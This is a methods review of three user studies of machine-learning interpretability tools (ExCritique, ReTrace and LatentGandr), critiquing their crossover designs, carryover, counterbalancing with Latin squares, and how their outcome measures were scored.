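Groups 1 and 2 alone would allow a fair comparison of the interfaces, since each interface appears once in each position and once with each dataset. However, everyone would see A-OKVQA first, so the effect of the dataset could not be distinguished from practice or fatigue. Vegas, Apa and Juristo (2016), in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*, accepted this limitation when they compared two ways of testing software. They gave all 22 students the same program in the first session so that students could not learn the next program's faults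 from each other before the second session a week later. Adding groups 3 and 4 separates the effect of the dataset from the effect of position.

Even with four groups, the study gives only weak evidence on whether ExCritique helps more with one dataset than with the other. Groups 1 and 4 used it with A-OKVQA and groups 2 and 3 used it with MMStar, so this comparison is between different people and loses the precision of a within-subject design.

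### More issues, but no better usability

Standard deviations are in brackets.

| Measure | ExCritique | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Issues found | 2.44 (1.41) | 1.69 (0.95) |
| Examples opened | 6.25 (1.57) | 5.56 (2.53) |
| SUS (0–100) | 69.69 (12.91) | 72.50 (10.95) |
| Raw NASA-TLX (0–100, lower is better) | 26.98 (18.10) | 27.76 (16.74) |

Participants found 0.75 more issues on average with ExCritique (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 1.47, p = .04, d_z = 0.56). The difference of 0.69 in examples opened (interval −0.71 to 2.09, p = .312) could easily be due to chance.

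The result for issues is fragile. In total, the 16 participants found 39 issues with ExCritique and 27 with the baseline. If just one participant who found one or two more issues with ExCritique than with the baseline had found one fewer with ExCritique, the p-value would have risen above .05. The researchers also tested two measures of performance, and correcting for both would lower the threshold to .025.

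The paper does not give the correlation between a person's two counts, but readers can calculate it. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.75/0.56 = 1.34, so the correlation is (1.41² + 0.95² − 1.34²)/(2 × 1.41 × 0.95), or about 0.41. This makes the variance of the average difference nearly 40% lower than with two separate groups of 16. Kitchenham, Madeyski and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of the Correlation in Crossover Experiments*, found average correlations of only 0.2 to 0.3 across 35 software engineering experiments. They suggest that short training may be one reason, since people who have barely learned a method may not perform consistently with it. This is also a concern here, because participants had only a five-minute demonstration.

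Participants also rated ExCritique higher for understanding the quality of the explanations (median 6.5 against 5.5 out of 7, p = .015) and how well the automatic scores performed (6.0 against 5.5, p = .011). These ratings show only that participants felt they understood more. Ratings of efficiency, transparency and trust did not differ reliably. Hossain and colleagues describe these five tests as exploratory and did not adjust the p-values. A Bonferroni correction would set the threshold at .01, which neither result for understanding meets.

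Participants found more issues when using ExCritique than when using the baseline, although the baseline scored slightly higher on SUS and workload was almost the same. Most of the NeuroViz questionnaire was about usability, and such questions alone would not have revealed this difference.

### What a count in ten minutes measures

Counting issues within a time limit measures how fast people find things they consider wrong. Speed matters to a developer with thousands of explanations to check, and the count depends on what people did rather than on how much they liked the interface. But the issues were participants' own judgements, as Hossain and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody verified them, so a false alarm counted as much as a real error. If 60% of the 39 issues found with ExCritique and 85% of the 27 found with the baseline were real, participants would have found about 23 real issues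 with each.

ExCritique could plausibly lead participants to raise more false alarms. A preset called "Contrastive, visually unsupported" suggests that something is wrong before the participant reads the explanation. Participants reported issues in 39 of the 100 examples they opened with ExCritique and 27 of the 89 (30%) they opened with the baseline. The filters may have led them to worse explanations, or the presets may have made them more inclined to object. Two experts who did not know which interface each report came from could check all 66 reports in a day or two.

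The instructions also suited ExCritique, because they encouraged participants to look at unusually high or low scores and at disagreements between scores, which its filters are best at finding. This is reasonable if developers work that way, and several of the developers the researchers interviewed before building the tool did want to start from the distribution of scores. Participants told only to look for bad explanations might have gained less from the filters.

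The moderator noted issues during the session, knowing which interface was on the screen, and the researchers do not report a second count. They did have a clear rule that several complaints about one example counted once. This stops a talkative participant from inflating the total, but a trivial complaint still counts as much as a serious one.

Hossain and colleagues think people found promising examples quickly with ExCritique and then spent longer analysing them, but they report no timings that would confirm this. Dividing ten minutes by the number of examples opened gives 1.6 minutes per example with ExCritique and 1.8 with the baseline, including search time. Hossain and colleagues also expect ExCritique's lead to grow as people get used to it. One participant said that finding problems became easy after a slow start, but the lead could also shrink in a longer session once people had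 reported the most obvious problems. The session recordings could show whether the lead was larger in the second five minutes than in the first.

### Separating the tool from the order

Drug researchers call this kind of study a two-period crossover, or an AB/BA design. Half the participants use A and then B, and the other half use B and then A. The period effect is the difference between the first and second turns, whichever tool people are using. Suppose that six people look for issues with an interactive interface, A, and a spreadsheet, B:

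| Participant | First turn | Second turn | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 5 | B: 4 | 1 |
| 2 | A: 3 | B: 3 | 0 |
| 3 | A: 7 | B: 5 | 2 |
| 4 | B: 2 | A: 5 | 3 |
| 5 | B: 4 | A: 6 | 2 |
| 6 | B: 3 | A: 7 | 4 |

A leads by an average of one issue among participants who used it first and by three among those who used it second. Practice helps whichever tool comes second, so it reduces A's lead in the first group and increases it in the second. If τ is the tool effect and π is the period effect, then τ − π = 1 and τ + π = 3. Half the sum gives τ = 2 issues, and half the difference gives π = 1 issue.

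A paired t-test, which ignores order, also estimates the tool effect at 2 because the groups are the same size, but it treats the gap between the groups as noise. The six differences have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the standard error is 1.41/√6 = 0.58. The differences have a standard deviation of only 1 around their own group's average, so the standard error of τ is ½ × √(1/3 + 1/3) = 0.41. If the groups were unequal, the paired test's estimate would also be wrong. With two people in the first group, four in the second, and the same average leads, it would put the tool effect at (2 × 1 + 4 × 3)/6 = 2.33 instead of 2.

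Hossain and colleagues used paired t-tests for the issues and the examples opened. If their four groups were equal in size, neither practice nor the choice of dataset biased the difference of 0.75, but both could have widened its confidence interval. An analysis that adjusted for them could raise or lower the p-value of .04, because it would also have to estimate two more effects from the same 16 people.

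Vegas and colleagues recommend a linear mixed model, a type of regression that can include the tool, the period and the order while giving each person their own baseline. In their experiment, students detected 55% of faults with one testing technique and 47% with the other. A Wilcoxon test on the paired results gave p = .133, and the mixed model gave p = .041. They present this as an example of what can go wrong when researchers leave out period and order. But the Wilcoxon test also differs from the mixed model in using ranks instead of the actual scores. Their published figures imply that a paired t-test, which uses the actual scores but leaves out period and order, would have given about .07, so a good part of the change comes from switching to the actual scores.

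Simple tests remain common. *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (Frattini, Fucci and Vegas, 2024), a review with the same main title as the 2016 guidelines, covers 67 experiments from papers that cited those guidelines. None of the analyses modelled period, order, differences between people and carryover together, and only two modelled carryover at all. Some researchers had assumed that counterbalancing made such modelling unnecessary, but Frattini and colleagues argue that counterbalancing only stops these effects from being mistaken for the effect of the tool, and that they still influence the data.

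### Why unequal carryover is hard to detect

Now suppose that people who start with A learn which combinations of scores signal trouble, and so find two more issues with B than they otherwise would. Everything else stays the same, and the group averages become:

| Order | First turn | Second turn |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | A: 5 | B: 6 |
| B, then A | B: 3 | A: 6 |

A's average lead is now −1 in one group and 3 in the other, so the estimated tool effect is 1, half its true value. The estimated period effect doubles to 2.

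The same averages could arise without carryover. A might add one issue and practice two, while the people who started with A happened to find one more issue than the others on either interface. Or the groups might be equally good, with A adding two issues in the first turn and none in the second, perhaps because tired people stop using the filters. The four averages in the table are not enough to determine how much each of these causes contributed. Vegas and colleagues make the same point about AB/BA designs in general.

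In the ExCritique study, carryover could have helped participants with whichever interface they used second. People who started with ExCritique may have learned from its presets what to look for in the spreadsheet. Those who started with the spreadsheet had ten minutes to get used to the three scores before using ExCritique, the more complicated interface. The published results do not include the counts by order, so readers cannot check whether either group's results look unusual.

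### The case against testing for carryover first

For many years, medical statisticians recommended a two-stage procedure. Researchers first compared the two order groups' average totals, which should be similar unless the carryovers differ, because everyone has used both treatments. In the example above, the averages are 11 and 9. If the difference was not significant, researchers compared the treatments within each person. Otherwise, they discarded the second period and compared the groups on the first period alone.

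The statistician Stephen Senn, who wrote a textbook on crossover trials, argues that nobody should ever use this procedure. The totals can also differ because one group has better performers by chance. Comparing treatments within each person removes that difference, but comparing first-period results does not. Researchers who follow the test therefore tend to rely on the first-period data in the samples where those data are most misleading.

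Senn (2020), in *Testing Times*, simulated 1,000 trials of 24 patients each, with no treatment effect and no carryover. At the 5% level, the within-person comparison gave 50 false positives and the first-period comparison gave 53, both close to the number expected by chance. The two-stage procedure, which uses the first-period comparison if a test detects carryover and the within-person comparison otherwise, gave 91. The carryover test wrongly detected carryover in 99 trials, and the first-period comparison gave a false positive in 48 of those.

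Researchers can still legitimately use only first-period data if they decide to before seeing any results. For ExCritique, that would mean comparing about eight people with eight others, far too few to reliably detect a difference of 0.75 issues.

A non-significant carryover test is also weak evidence that there was no carryover. The test compares different people, so it has little power, and Senn calls it an abuse of testing to conclude from such a result that there was no carryover. Vegas and colleagues also warn that the test can miss real carryover, but they conclude from a p-value of .774 with 22 students that there was none in their own experiment.

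The two sides also disagree about what to do instead. Senn concludes in *The controversy over the AB/BA design* that an adequate washout period is the only defence. Vegas and colleagues reply, in effect, that software engineers cannot use one because people cannot deliberately unlearn a technique. They advise researchers who expect carryover to use separate groups, plan a design that can estimate it, or keep the simple design and discuss the risk. They also cite an analysis of 324 crossover drug trials, in which tests at the 10% level found carryover in 37 trials on one outcome and 34 on another, close to the 32 expected by chance. This suggests that carryover is uncommon in drug trials, but it is weak evidence about software tools.

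A study can estimate carryover by adding groups who use the same tool twice. *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015) describes a version of this design for large online experiments, in which half the users switch and half do not. The ExCritique study could easily add such groups because it has two datasets. It could then compare people who used the baseline after ExCritique with people who used the baseline twice. A group who used ExCritique twice would show how much people improve with practice, which would help test the researchers' prediction that ExCritique's lead will grow. The study would need many more than 16 participants, because people who use only one interface provide no within-person comparison between the two.

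## ReTrace: three views of a model's reasoning in a balanced order

In November 2025, Felder and colleagues compared three ways of reading a reasoning trace, the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer: two ReTrace visualisations and the raw text. Raw text is a natural baseline because language model interfaces increasingly show traces alongside answers, as Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues point out in *Explaining Too Much?* (2026). The ExCritique study used both possible orders of its two interfaces. Three interfaces have six possible orders and seven have 5,040, so researchers need a method for choosing among them.

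### Nine questions about each trace

The 18 participants came from a university mailing list. Eleven worked or studied in computer science and engineering, and the rest came from the humanities, social sciences and natural sciences. Each joined a one-on-one video call of about an hour and received €15. After a tutorial on a sample trace, they completed three trials with no time limit, each with a different view and problem.

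The Space-Filling view gives each phase of the reasoning a box with a one-sentence summary. Clicking a box reveals smaller phases and then the original text. The Timeline arranges the phases from left to right and makes longer phases wider. The researchers had also tried a node-and-arrow diagram with four experts, but dropped it because it offered no advantage on dense traces.

The three problems were to find the total number of hair clips sold in two months, to find the number of years between two events in a passage about a medieval war, and to solve a logic puzzle about four houses. DeepSeek-R1 generated the traces, and Gemini 2.5 Pro divided them into phases and summarised them.

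Participants answered nine questions about each trace. They summarised the model's strategy, found the step at which it became confident in its answer, said whether it had checked its work and how, estimated the percentage of the reasoning spent on checking, and pointed out unnecessary steps. They also judged whether the model's answer was correct, how sure they were of that judgement and how sound the reasoning was. Two researchers graded the summaries from 0 to 2 without knowing which view each came from.

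Participants also rated each view on NASA-TLX and the Single Ease Question, which asks how easy a task was on a scale from 1 to 7. According to the paper's account of the procedure, they did this immediately after each trial, but according to an earlier passage, they did it after all three. If they waited until the end, they would have rated two of the views from memory.

### The live tool beside the questions

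Felder and colleagues ran the study in ReVISit, free software for visualisation experiments in a web browser. Ding, Wilburn and colleagues explain in *reVISit* that the researcher writes a file describing the study and supplies the pages participants will see, which the software turns into a website. A page can contain a working web application, so participants used the live ReTrace system, with the questions in a panel to its left. A drawer at the bottom held the original problem and the model's answer. The software also assigned each participant an order and recorded the time spent on each trial.

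The study file consists of blocks, each with its own rule for ordering its contents. *ReVISit 2* (Cutler, Wilburn and colleagues, 2025) describes four rules: fixed, random, Latin square and dynamic, which chooses the next page based on a participant's earlier answers. Blocks can sit inside other blocks. In an example from *reVISit* (Visualization Design Lab, 2024), the introduction, training, experiment and survey follow a fixed sequence, while a Latin square orders the conditions inside the experiment. Researchers can click through the sequences that successive participants would get, to catch mistakes quickly before anyone takes part. *reVISit Tutorial* (Visualization Design Lab, 2026) also shows how a study link can restrict people to one condition, which is useful when separate groups should see different conditions.

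Even when software assigns people to balanced orders, a Latin square can become unbalanced if people recruited online drop out. Cutler and colleagues therefore ran the conditions of one experiment as separate studies. ReVISit lets researchers reject incomplete sessions to keep the right number of people in each order. Felder and colleagues did not have this problem because all 18 people completed all three trials.

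### Comprehension, ease and preference

Counts are out of 18 people, and the other figures are medians.

| Measure | Raw text | Space-Filling | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of strategy summary (0–2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Found the confident step | 11 | 13 | 8 |
| Identified any checking methods | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| Error in estimated share of checking (percentage points) | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
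| Judged the model's answer correctly | 17 | 17 | 16 |
| Ease (1–7) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Workload (0–100, lower is better) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| Preferred this view | 1 | 11 | 6 |

The conditions differed most in how accurately participants estimated the share of the trace the model spent checking its work. Estimates were significantly more accurate with Space-Filling than with the raw text (p = .001 after correction for multiple comparisons). But both visualisations display the share of each phase. Checking took up 65.3% of the steps in one trace and 88.3% in another, so rounding either figure to a whole number gives an error of exactly 0.3 points. Most participants using the visualisations probably read the answer off the screen. With the raw text, they had to estimate the share and also guess which steps Gemini would classify as checking rather than solving.

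The strategy summaries have a milder version of this problem, because both visualisations contain summaries that participants could paraphrase. These help someone who wants a quick account of a long trace, but paraphrasing them is weaker evidence that participants understood the reasoning. If Gemini had misdescribed a phase, participants might have repeated the mistake.

Finding the confident step took more work, since people using the visualisations had to open phases and look inside. Participants did worst on this task with the Timeline, but the gap of five people between it and Space-Filling could be due to chance. An exact paired test counts only people who were right with one view and wrong with the other, so the lowest p-value a gap of five can give is .0625. The marking is also debatable, because four participants using the visualisations chose a much earlier step, and one explained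 that the model had already solved the problem by then. They may have understood the trace better than their marks suggest.

Felder and colleagues acknowledge that judging the model's answer was too easy to reveal differences between the views. Median confidence in these judgements was 4 or 5 out of 5 with every view, and ratings of the reasoning's soundness were similar. Testing whether a view helps people trust a model only when they should would take harder problems, including some that the model gets wrong. The time people took also did not differ reliably between views. The researchers suggest that people spent time exploring the unfamiliar visualisations, or that the clicking cancelled out any gain in speed.

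Space-Filling was the most popular view, preferred by eleven people. It also did best or joint best on every scored measure in the table and had the lowest workload (p = .014 against the raw text). Participants rated the Timeline easiest (p = .016 against the raw text), and six preferred it, while only one preferred the raw text. Yet fewer people found the confident step, identified checking methods or judged the answer correctly with the Timeline than with the raw text. These gaps are only three, three and one people, so they don't show that the Timeline harms understanding. But ease ratings alone would have put the Timeline first, and the scored answers don't support that ranking.

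Felder and colleagues conclude that both visualisations improved comprehension. The evidence is moderate for Space-Filling but weak for the Timeline, because the Timeline's clearest gains were on questions whose answers it displayed. Comparing each person's preference with their scores could show whether the six who preferred the Timeline understood more with it, but with only one trial per view, the answer would be very uncertain.

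### From random orders to balanced ones

Shuffling the tools separately for each participant can put some tools in a given position more often than others. With three tools and 18 people, each tool comes first six times on average, with a standard deviation of 2, so it would not be unusual for a tool to come first four or eight times.

A Latin square balances the positions of the tools. It is a grid whose rows are orders and whose columns are positions, with each tool appearing once in every row and column. For the raw text (R), Space-Filling (S) and the Timeline (T), one Latin square is RST, STR, TRS. If a third of the participants follow each row, every view comes first, second and third equally often. MacKenzie (2013), in *Within-subjects vs. Between-subjects Designs*, therefore advises recruiting participants in a multiple of the number of conditions.

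The square still repeats some sequences, a weakness the University of Waterloo's *Balanced Latin Square Generator* illustrates with three conditions. In the square above, S immediately follows R in two of the three orders, but T never does. If the raw text makes the next view look good, only Space-Filling benefits.

A balanced Latin square corrects this imbalance. With three tools, it takes all six possible orders:

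| Order | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raw text | Space-Filling | Timeline |
| 2 | Space-Filling | Timeline | Raw text |
| 3 | Timeline | Raw text | Space-Filling |
| 4 | Timeline | Space-Filling | Raw text |
| 5 | Raw text | Timeline | Space-Filling |
| 6 | Space-Filling | Raw text | Timeline |

Each view takes each position twice and comes immediately after each of the others twice. Eighteen participants allow three people per order.

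Felder and colleagues also had to vary which problem went with which view, as the ExCritique study did with its two datasets. Eighteen people are enough for this too. The three people who share an order of views can take the problems in the sequences 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, which pairs each view with each problem six times across the study. Using 3-2-1, 2-1-3 and 1-3-2 instead for orders 4 to 6 also balances the sequence of problems.

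The researchers say they balanced both views and problems but do not give the exact scheme. Such gaps are common enough that *PLanet* (2025) introduces a small programming language for writing out assignment schemes in full. The language could express 11 of 12 experiments from a sample of recent papers on human–computer interaction, and it helped make explicit some design choices that the papers had described loosely.

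### The construction for any number of tools

Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, showed how to balance k treatments with k orders when k is even and 2k when it is odd. The CBU statistics Wiki's *Counterbalancing for immediate sequential effects* gives the steps:

1. Number the tools from 1 to k. Write the first order as 1, 2, k, 3, k − 1, 4 and so on, until every tool appears.
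2. Add 1 to every number to get the next order, replacing k + 1 with 1. Repeat until there are k orders.
3. If k is even, stop. If k is odd, add the reverse of every order, which makes 2k.

For four tools this gives 1243, 2314, 3421 and 4132, in which every tool comes immediately after every other exactly once.

A clock with k hours shows why the method works. With four tools, the order 1243 moves one hour from 1 to 2, two hours from 2 to 4, and three hours from 4 round to 3, so every possible step appears once. Adding 1 to each number keeps the steps the same but starts them from a different hour. Across the four orders, each tool therefore comes immediately before each of the other three once.

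With seven tools, the first order is 1273645 and its steps are 1, 5, 3, 3, 5 and 1, so steps of 2, 4 and 6 are missing. Reversing the order turns a step of 1 into 6, 5 into 2 and 3 into 4, so the reversed orders supply the missing steps. Designs with three or five tools need reversed orders for the same reason. Single balanced squares exist for some larger odd numbers, the smallest being nine, but adding the reversed orders works for any odd number of tools.

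### Seven tools and 31 people

These 14 orders, out of 5,040, balance seven tools:

| Order | Reversed |
|---|---|
| 1 2 7 3 6 4 5 | 5 4 6 3 7 2 1 |
| 2 3 1 4 7 5 6 | 6 5 7 4 1 3 2 |
| 3 4 2 5 1 6 7 | 7 6 1 5 2 4 3 |
| 4 5 3 6 2 7 1 | 1 7 2 6 3 5 4 |
| 5 6 4 7 3 1 2 | 2 1 3 7 4 6 5 |
| 6 7 5 1 4 2 3 | 3 2 4 1 5 7 6 |
| 7 1 6 2 5 3 4 | 4 3 5 2 6 1 7 |

If two people used each order, for 28 people in total, every tool would appear in every position four times and come immediately after every other tool four times. Three more people could each use an order that starts with a different tool, so every tool would come first four or five times.

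The NeuroViz study had 31 participants and used random orders. If Sharma and Rawassizadeh shuffled the seven tools independently for each person, a given tool would come first 31/7 ≈ 4.4 times on average, with a standard deviation of √(31 × 1/7 × 6/7), or about 1.9. There would be roughly a 55% chance that at least one tool came first at most once or at least eight times. The number of times a given tool came immediately before another given tool would have the same average and standard deviation.

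The damage depends on how much a tool's position in the order affects its score. Suppose that people score whichever tool they use first five SUS points higher because they are fresh. If one tool came first eight times and another only once, the comparison between them would shift by 7/31 × 5 = 1.1 points. That is tiny compared with NeuroViz's 21-point lead over Netron, but over a third of its 3-point lead over TensorFlow Playground. A more typical gap of three first places would shift the comparison by about half a point. Random order was therefore a minor weakness of that study, but a list of 14 orders would have largely removed it with no downside.

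### Carryover that survives balancing

Balancing the orders makes each tool come immediately before every other tool equally often, but it doesn't remove the effect that one tool can have on ratings of the next. Suppose that the Timeline looks cluttered straight after Space-Filling, so that people rate its ease 1.5 points lower, and that no other pairing has any effect. Space-Filling comes immediately before the Timeline in two of the six orders, so the Timeline's average falls by 1.5 × 2/6 = 0.5 points, and the other averages stay the same. Recruiting more people in the same six orders would not reduce this bias.

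Williams devised his designs so that researchers could estimate carryover and adjust for it. The usual adjustment assumes that a tool has the same effect on whichever tool comes next, so it would miss a problem specific to one pair, such as the Timeline looking worse only after Space-Filling. Researchers could in principle estimate a separate effect for each of the six ordered pairs, but in a study of 18 people, each pair would occur in only six people's sessions.

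MacKenzie suggests checking whether groups who used different orders differ overall, and treats a non-significant result as a sign that counterbalancing worked. This check has the weakness that Senn identified in carryover tests, because it compares different people. With three people per order, it would miss all but very large effects. MacKenzie's safer advice is to use separate groups if there is reason to expect that one condition will help or harm another unequally.

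Carryover can also last longer than one trial. Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design* explains that statisticians usually consider carryover only from the treatment immediately before, because if that is negligible, carryover from earlier treatments usually is too. This assumption suits drugs, which wear off, better than knowledge. One ReTrace participant said the visualisations, unlike the raw text, had revealed that part of the reasoning was verification. Someone who learned this in the first trial would still know it in the third. In four of the six orders, people read the raw text after at least one visualisation, so this kind of learning would tend to make the raw text look better than it is.

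Seeing the questions in one trial can also affect answers in later ones. All three trials used the same nine questions, so from the second trial onwards participants knew to look for checking and for the moment of confidence. This practice could help people more with the raw text than with a visualisation that already labels the phases. *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (Ho and Min, 2025) discusses an experiment on attitudes to foreign aid in which asking people's opinion beforehand seems to have changed the measured effect of giving them information.

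Using only the first trial would remove the effect of the questions but leave six people per view. Even those results would not be entirely free of carryover, because the tutorial had already shown everyone all three views.

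## LatentGandr: rebuilding a target image with each of two tools

The ReTrace visualisations displayed the answers to some of the study's questions, and researchers had to grade others by hand. Rebuilding a target image avoids both problems. An image generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. The participant sees a target picture and uses a tool to change the numbers until the generator's picture matches it. The same generator made the target, so software can score the attempt by calculating the distance between the two latent codes.

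Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used this task in a pilot study to compare their new tool, LatentGandr, with an older one, GANSlider. Both tools control StyleGAN2, an image generator whose latent codes can have 512 numbers. That would be too many sliders to manage, so both tools use principal component analysis to find the directions in which the codes vary most. GANSlider finds one set of directions for the whole collection of pictures and gives each direction a slider with preview images along it. LatentGandr divides the collection into neighbourhoods of similar pictures and finds separate directions for each. The user chooses a neighbourhood on a map and then picks images from grids that each cover two directions.

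### Where the task came from

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) devised the task in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* to measure how well people understand a generator's controls. They kept the interface the same and changed the model behind it. Participants saw a live percentage showing how closely their image matched the target, and a trial ended when it reached 90%, or 75% for handwritten digits. Participants could also move on after trying for 30 to 45 seconds.

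The researchers ran two think-aloud studies, with 3 and 10 people, and two online studies, with 90 and 105. In the 90-person study, some participants worked with pictures of simple shapes that varied in five properties, such as size and rotation. One model had a separate control for each property. The second, an autoencoder, had controls that each changed several properties at once, and the third, a variational autoencoder, fell in between. Fifteen participants rebuilt target pictures with all three models in random order. Another 15 took a quiz on the same models, guessing from example pictures whether a hidden control was set to low, medium or high.

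| Measure | Autoencoder | Variational autoencoder | One control per property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding: targets matched | 15% | 51% | 75% |
| Rebuilding: difficulty (1–7) | 6.9 | 6.2 | 4.2 |
| Quiz: correct answers | 61% | 76% | 75% |
| Quiz: "I'm confident I'm right" (1–5) | 3.99 | 4.12 | 3.95 |
| Quiz: "The dial makes sense" (1–5) | 3.86 | 4.01 | 3.80 |

People who took the quiz were about as confident with the autoencoder as with the model that had one control per property, and said its controls made about as much sense. Those ratings did not reflect a difference that was obvious when other people tried to use the controls. But the difficulty ratings from the rebuilding task did track performance, so ratings can be informative when people have just attempted something that tests their understanding. Students who freely explored NeuroViz and competing tools had no such test before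 rating them.

A task with right answers can also be a poor test. On a second dataset, made up of curves, people answered 81% of quiz questions correctly with the autoencoder and 65% with the model that had one control per property. Quiz participants in the think-aloud pilot matched pictures by eye without working out what the controls did, and the autoencoder's examples sometimes made this very easy.

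People can also rebuild a target without understanding the controls. In the think-aloud study of 10 people, some moved one control at a time and watched whether the percentage rose. One said this took so little thought that they could hold a conversation at the same time. Eight of the 10 also said the percentage did not match how similar the pictures looked.

The study of 105 people used handwritten digits and gave each person only one model. Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who matched none of their seven targets, partly to remove people who had given up. This kept 88% of those who used a model with a separate control for the digit, but only 42% of those who used an autoencoder with ten controls. Those who remained matched 71% and 35% of targets, respectively. If everyone excluded had matched none, the rates for all participants would be about 62% and 15%, so the exclusions made the autoencoder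 look better than it was.

### GANSlider's own study

*GANSlider* (Dang, Mecke and Buschek, 2022) reversed the design by keeping one model and changing the interface. It compared plain sliders with "filmstrip" sliders, which each show five preview images. In an online within-subject study, 138 people rebuilt seven faces with each type, using between one and ten sliders. Half started with plain sliders and half with filmstrips.

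The researchers did not show participants the remaining distance to the target, because some participants in the earlier research had relied on it and ignored the sliders. Each participant started from the same seven faces with both slider types, but each face had a new target and a different number of sliders the second time, so that participants could not reuse solutions. Participants rated their workload after every task, while it was fresh in their minds.

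People made fewer moves with filmstrips than with plain sliders and overshot the right setting less often. Of the 51 people who commented on the two types, 37% said they preferred filmstrips and 8% preferred plain sliders. Yet Dang and colleagues found no significant overall difference in speed, accuracy or workload. The previews changed how people worked, but people may have spent extra time looking at them. The final scores don't show this change in behaviour, and someone who read only the comments would expect an improvement in results that the researchers did not find.

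### Fifteen students and six animals

The LatentGandr study was much smaller, with fifteen university students from fields including computer science, mathematics and art taking part in person. Each student rebuilt six pictures of wild animals with GANSlider's filmstrips and six with LatentGandr, using the tools in a random order. They had no time limit and ended each trial by pressing "Done" or "Skip". After all twelve trials, they completed one questionnaire with five workload questions, four ratings and three open questions.

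Li and colleagues report that accuracy was comparable, but participants needed more interactions and more time with LatentGandr. They graph the distribution of distances but give no significance test or confidence interval for the difference. With 15 participants, a paired comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if d_z is about 0.78 or more, so the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either tool.

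The number of interactions is also hard to interpret, so time is the fairer measure of effort here. Choosing a neighbourhood on LatentGandr's map adds steps that GANSlider doesn't have, while one click in a grid sets two directions at once.

In the open answers, participants generally found LatentGandr better for choosing a starting point and GANSlider more intuitive for fine-tuning, and several suggested combining them. But they gave these opinions after using both tools, so they may not have remembered the first one well. Ross and colleagues had dropped a difficulty rating from the end of their own sessions because participants said the first model was easy to forget.

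### Training on both tools before the first trial

Sessions averaged 55 minutes, including 30 minutes of training. The researchers demonstrated both tools, and participants practised with each on pictures of cats or dogs, so they did not see the wild animals in advance. This was much more training than the five-minute demonstration in the ExCritique study, and it should have reduced the number of early trials that participants spent learning the controls.

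Training participants on both tools first should also make carryover more equal, which reduces the bias it causes. If only people who start with LatentGandr learn how animal pictures can vary, they bring that knowledge to GANSlider, but people who start with GANSlider have none to bring to LatentGandr. When everyone has practised with both tools, the two groups begin with more similar knowledge.

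The drawback, as with the ReTrace tutorial, is that even the first-tool results come from people who have already seen the other tool. Participants also have longer to forget their training on the second tool, because they complete six trials with the first before using it. A short refresher before each set of trials would fix that. Equal training can still leave people less skilled with the more complicated tool, so a stricter study would have participants practise until they could match an easy target with each.

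### The same six targets twice

Participants appear to have rebuilt the same six animals with both tools. The tools use different directions, so participants could not reuse their settings, but they could remember what to look for, such as the angle of a leopard's head, and whether a match had been possible. This would help with whichever tool they used second.

Random tool order balances that advantage only on average. If software chose the order independently for each of the 15 people, there was a 30% chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 5. Each trial took about two minutes. If people worked 30 seconds faster on targets they had seen before, a 10 to 5 split would shift the comparison of times by 10 seconds in favour of the tool that more people used second. Using two sets of targets and swapping them between tools, as the ExCritique study did with its datasets, would remove the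 advantage of remembering particular pictures.

A break between sessions would not make participants forget the target image. *Canvas3D* (2025), a within-subject study of two interfaces for arranging objects in generated images, also asked participants to match a target. They rested for ten minutes between sessions, which is not long enough to forget a picture.

### When people choose when to stop

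Li and colleagues set no time limit because they wanted people to explore carefully and without stress. Each participant could therefore decide how much longer to work for a closer match. Suppose a participant gets within 12 units of the target after one minute with either tool. They stop there with GANSlider, but continue for another minute with LatentGandr and get within 10. LatentGandr then looks slower but more accurate, even if GANSlider would also have reached 10 in two minutes.

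In the pilot, people spent longer with LatentGandr and did not end up clearly closer to the target, which counts against using it to reach a known target quickly. Comparing distances from the target at fixed times, such as after 30, 60 and 90 seconds, would show how much of the extra time was useful. The logs should make this possible without asking anyone to hurry. Both earlier studies analysed how the error changed during a trial.

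The "Skip" button also makes the scores harder to interpret. In the GANSlider study, the faces people gave up on were much further from their targets, and the researchers left skipped trials out of most analyses. Li and colleagues do not say how they treated skips. If they excluded skipped trials, a tool that made people give up more often would look more accurate, much as the hardest model did after the exclusions in the handwritten-digit study.

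### Distances that people cannot see

In the pilot, the researchers measured accuracy as the straight-line distance between two codes in StyleGAN2's style space. Each code is an intermediate list of numbers that the generator uses to draw a picture. In several cases, the researchers thought the picture made with LatentGandr looked closer to the target even though its code was further away.

A picture can have a smaller distance from the target and still look less like it. Suppose that changing one number turns an animal's head and changing another slightly alters the shading of its fur. A picture that is wrong only on the head, by 1 unit, has a distance of 1, while one that is wrong only on the fur, by 3 units, has a distance of 3. Most people would probably still call the second picture the better match.

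Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, tested how visible such changes are by showing 185 people pictures from four generators, including two versions of StyleGAN2. When the researchers moved the codes along the directions that affect the image least, only 48.5% of people reported seeing any change. Along the directions that affect it most, 93.5% did, although those steps were five to ten times smaller. *A Design Space of Visual Interfaces for Generative Image Models* (2026), whose contact author also worked on LatentGandr, notes that equal distances often produce very unequal visible changes.

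A few examples chosen by the tool's own developers are weak evidence that LatentGandr's pictures generally looked better. The pilot probably produced up to 90 pairs of rebuilt pictures, one pair for each person and target. In about an hour, judges who did not know which tool made which picture could go through all the pairs and pick the picture closer to the target in each. Dang and colleagues also used a face-recognition network's estimate of how different the two faces were, though that would not suit leopards.

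The targets may also have been impossible to reach exactly with either tool. The GANSlider study created each target by moving the sliders, so some slider setting always reproduced it exactly. Li and colleagues sampled their six targets at random and gave each tool eight directions, but do not report how close each tool could get.

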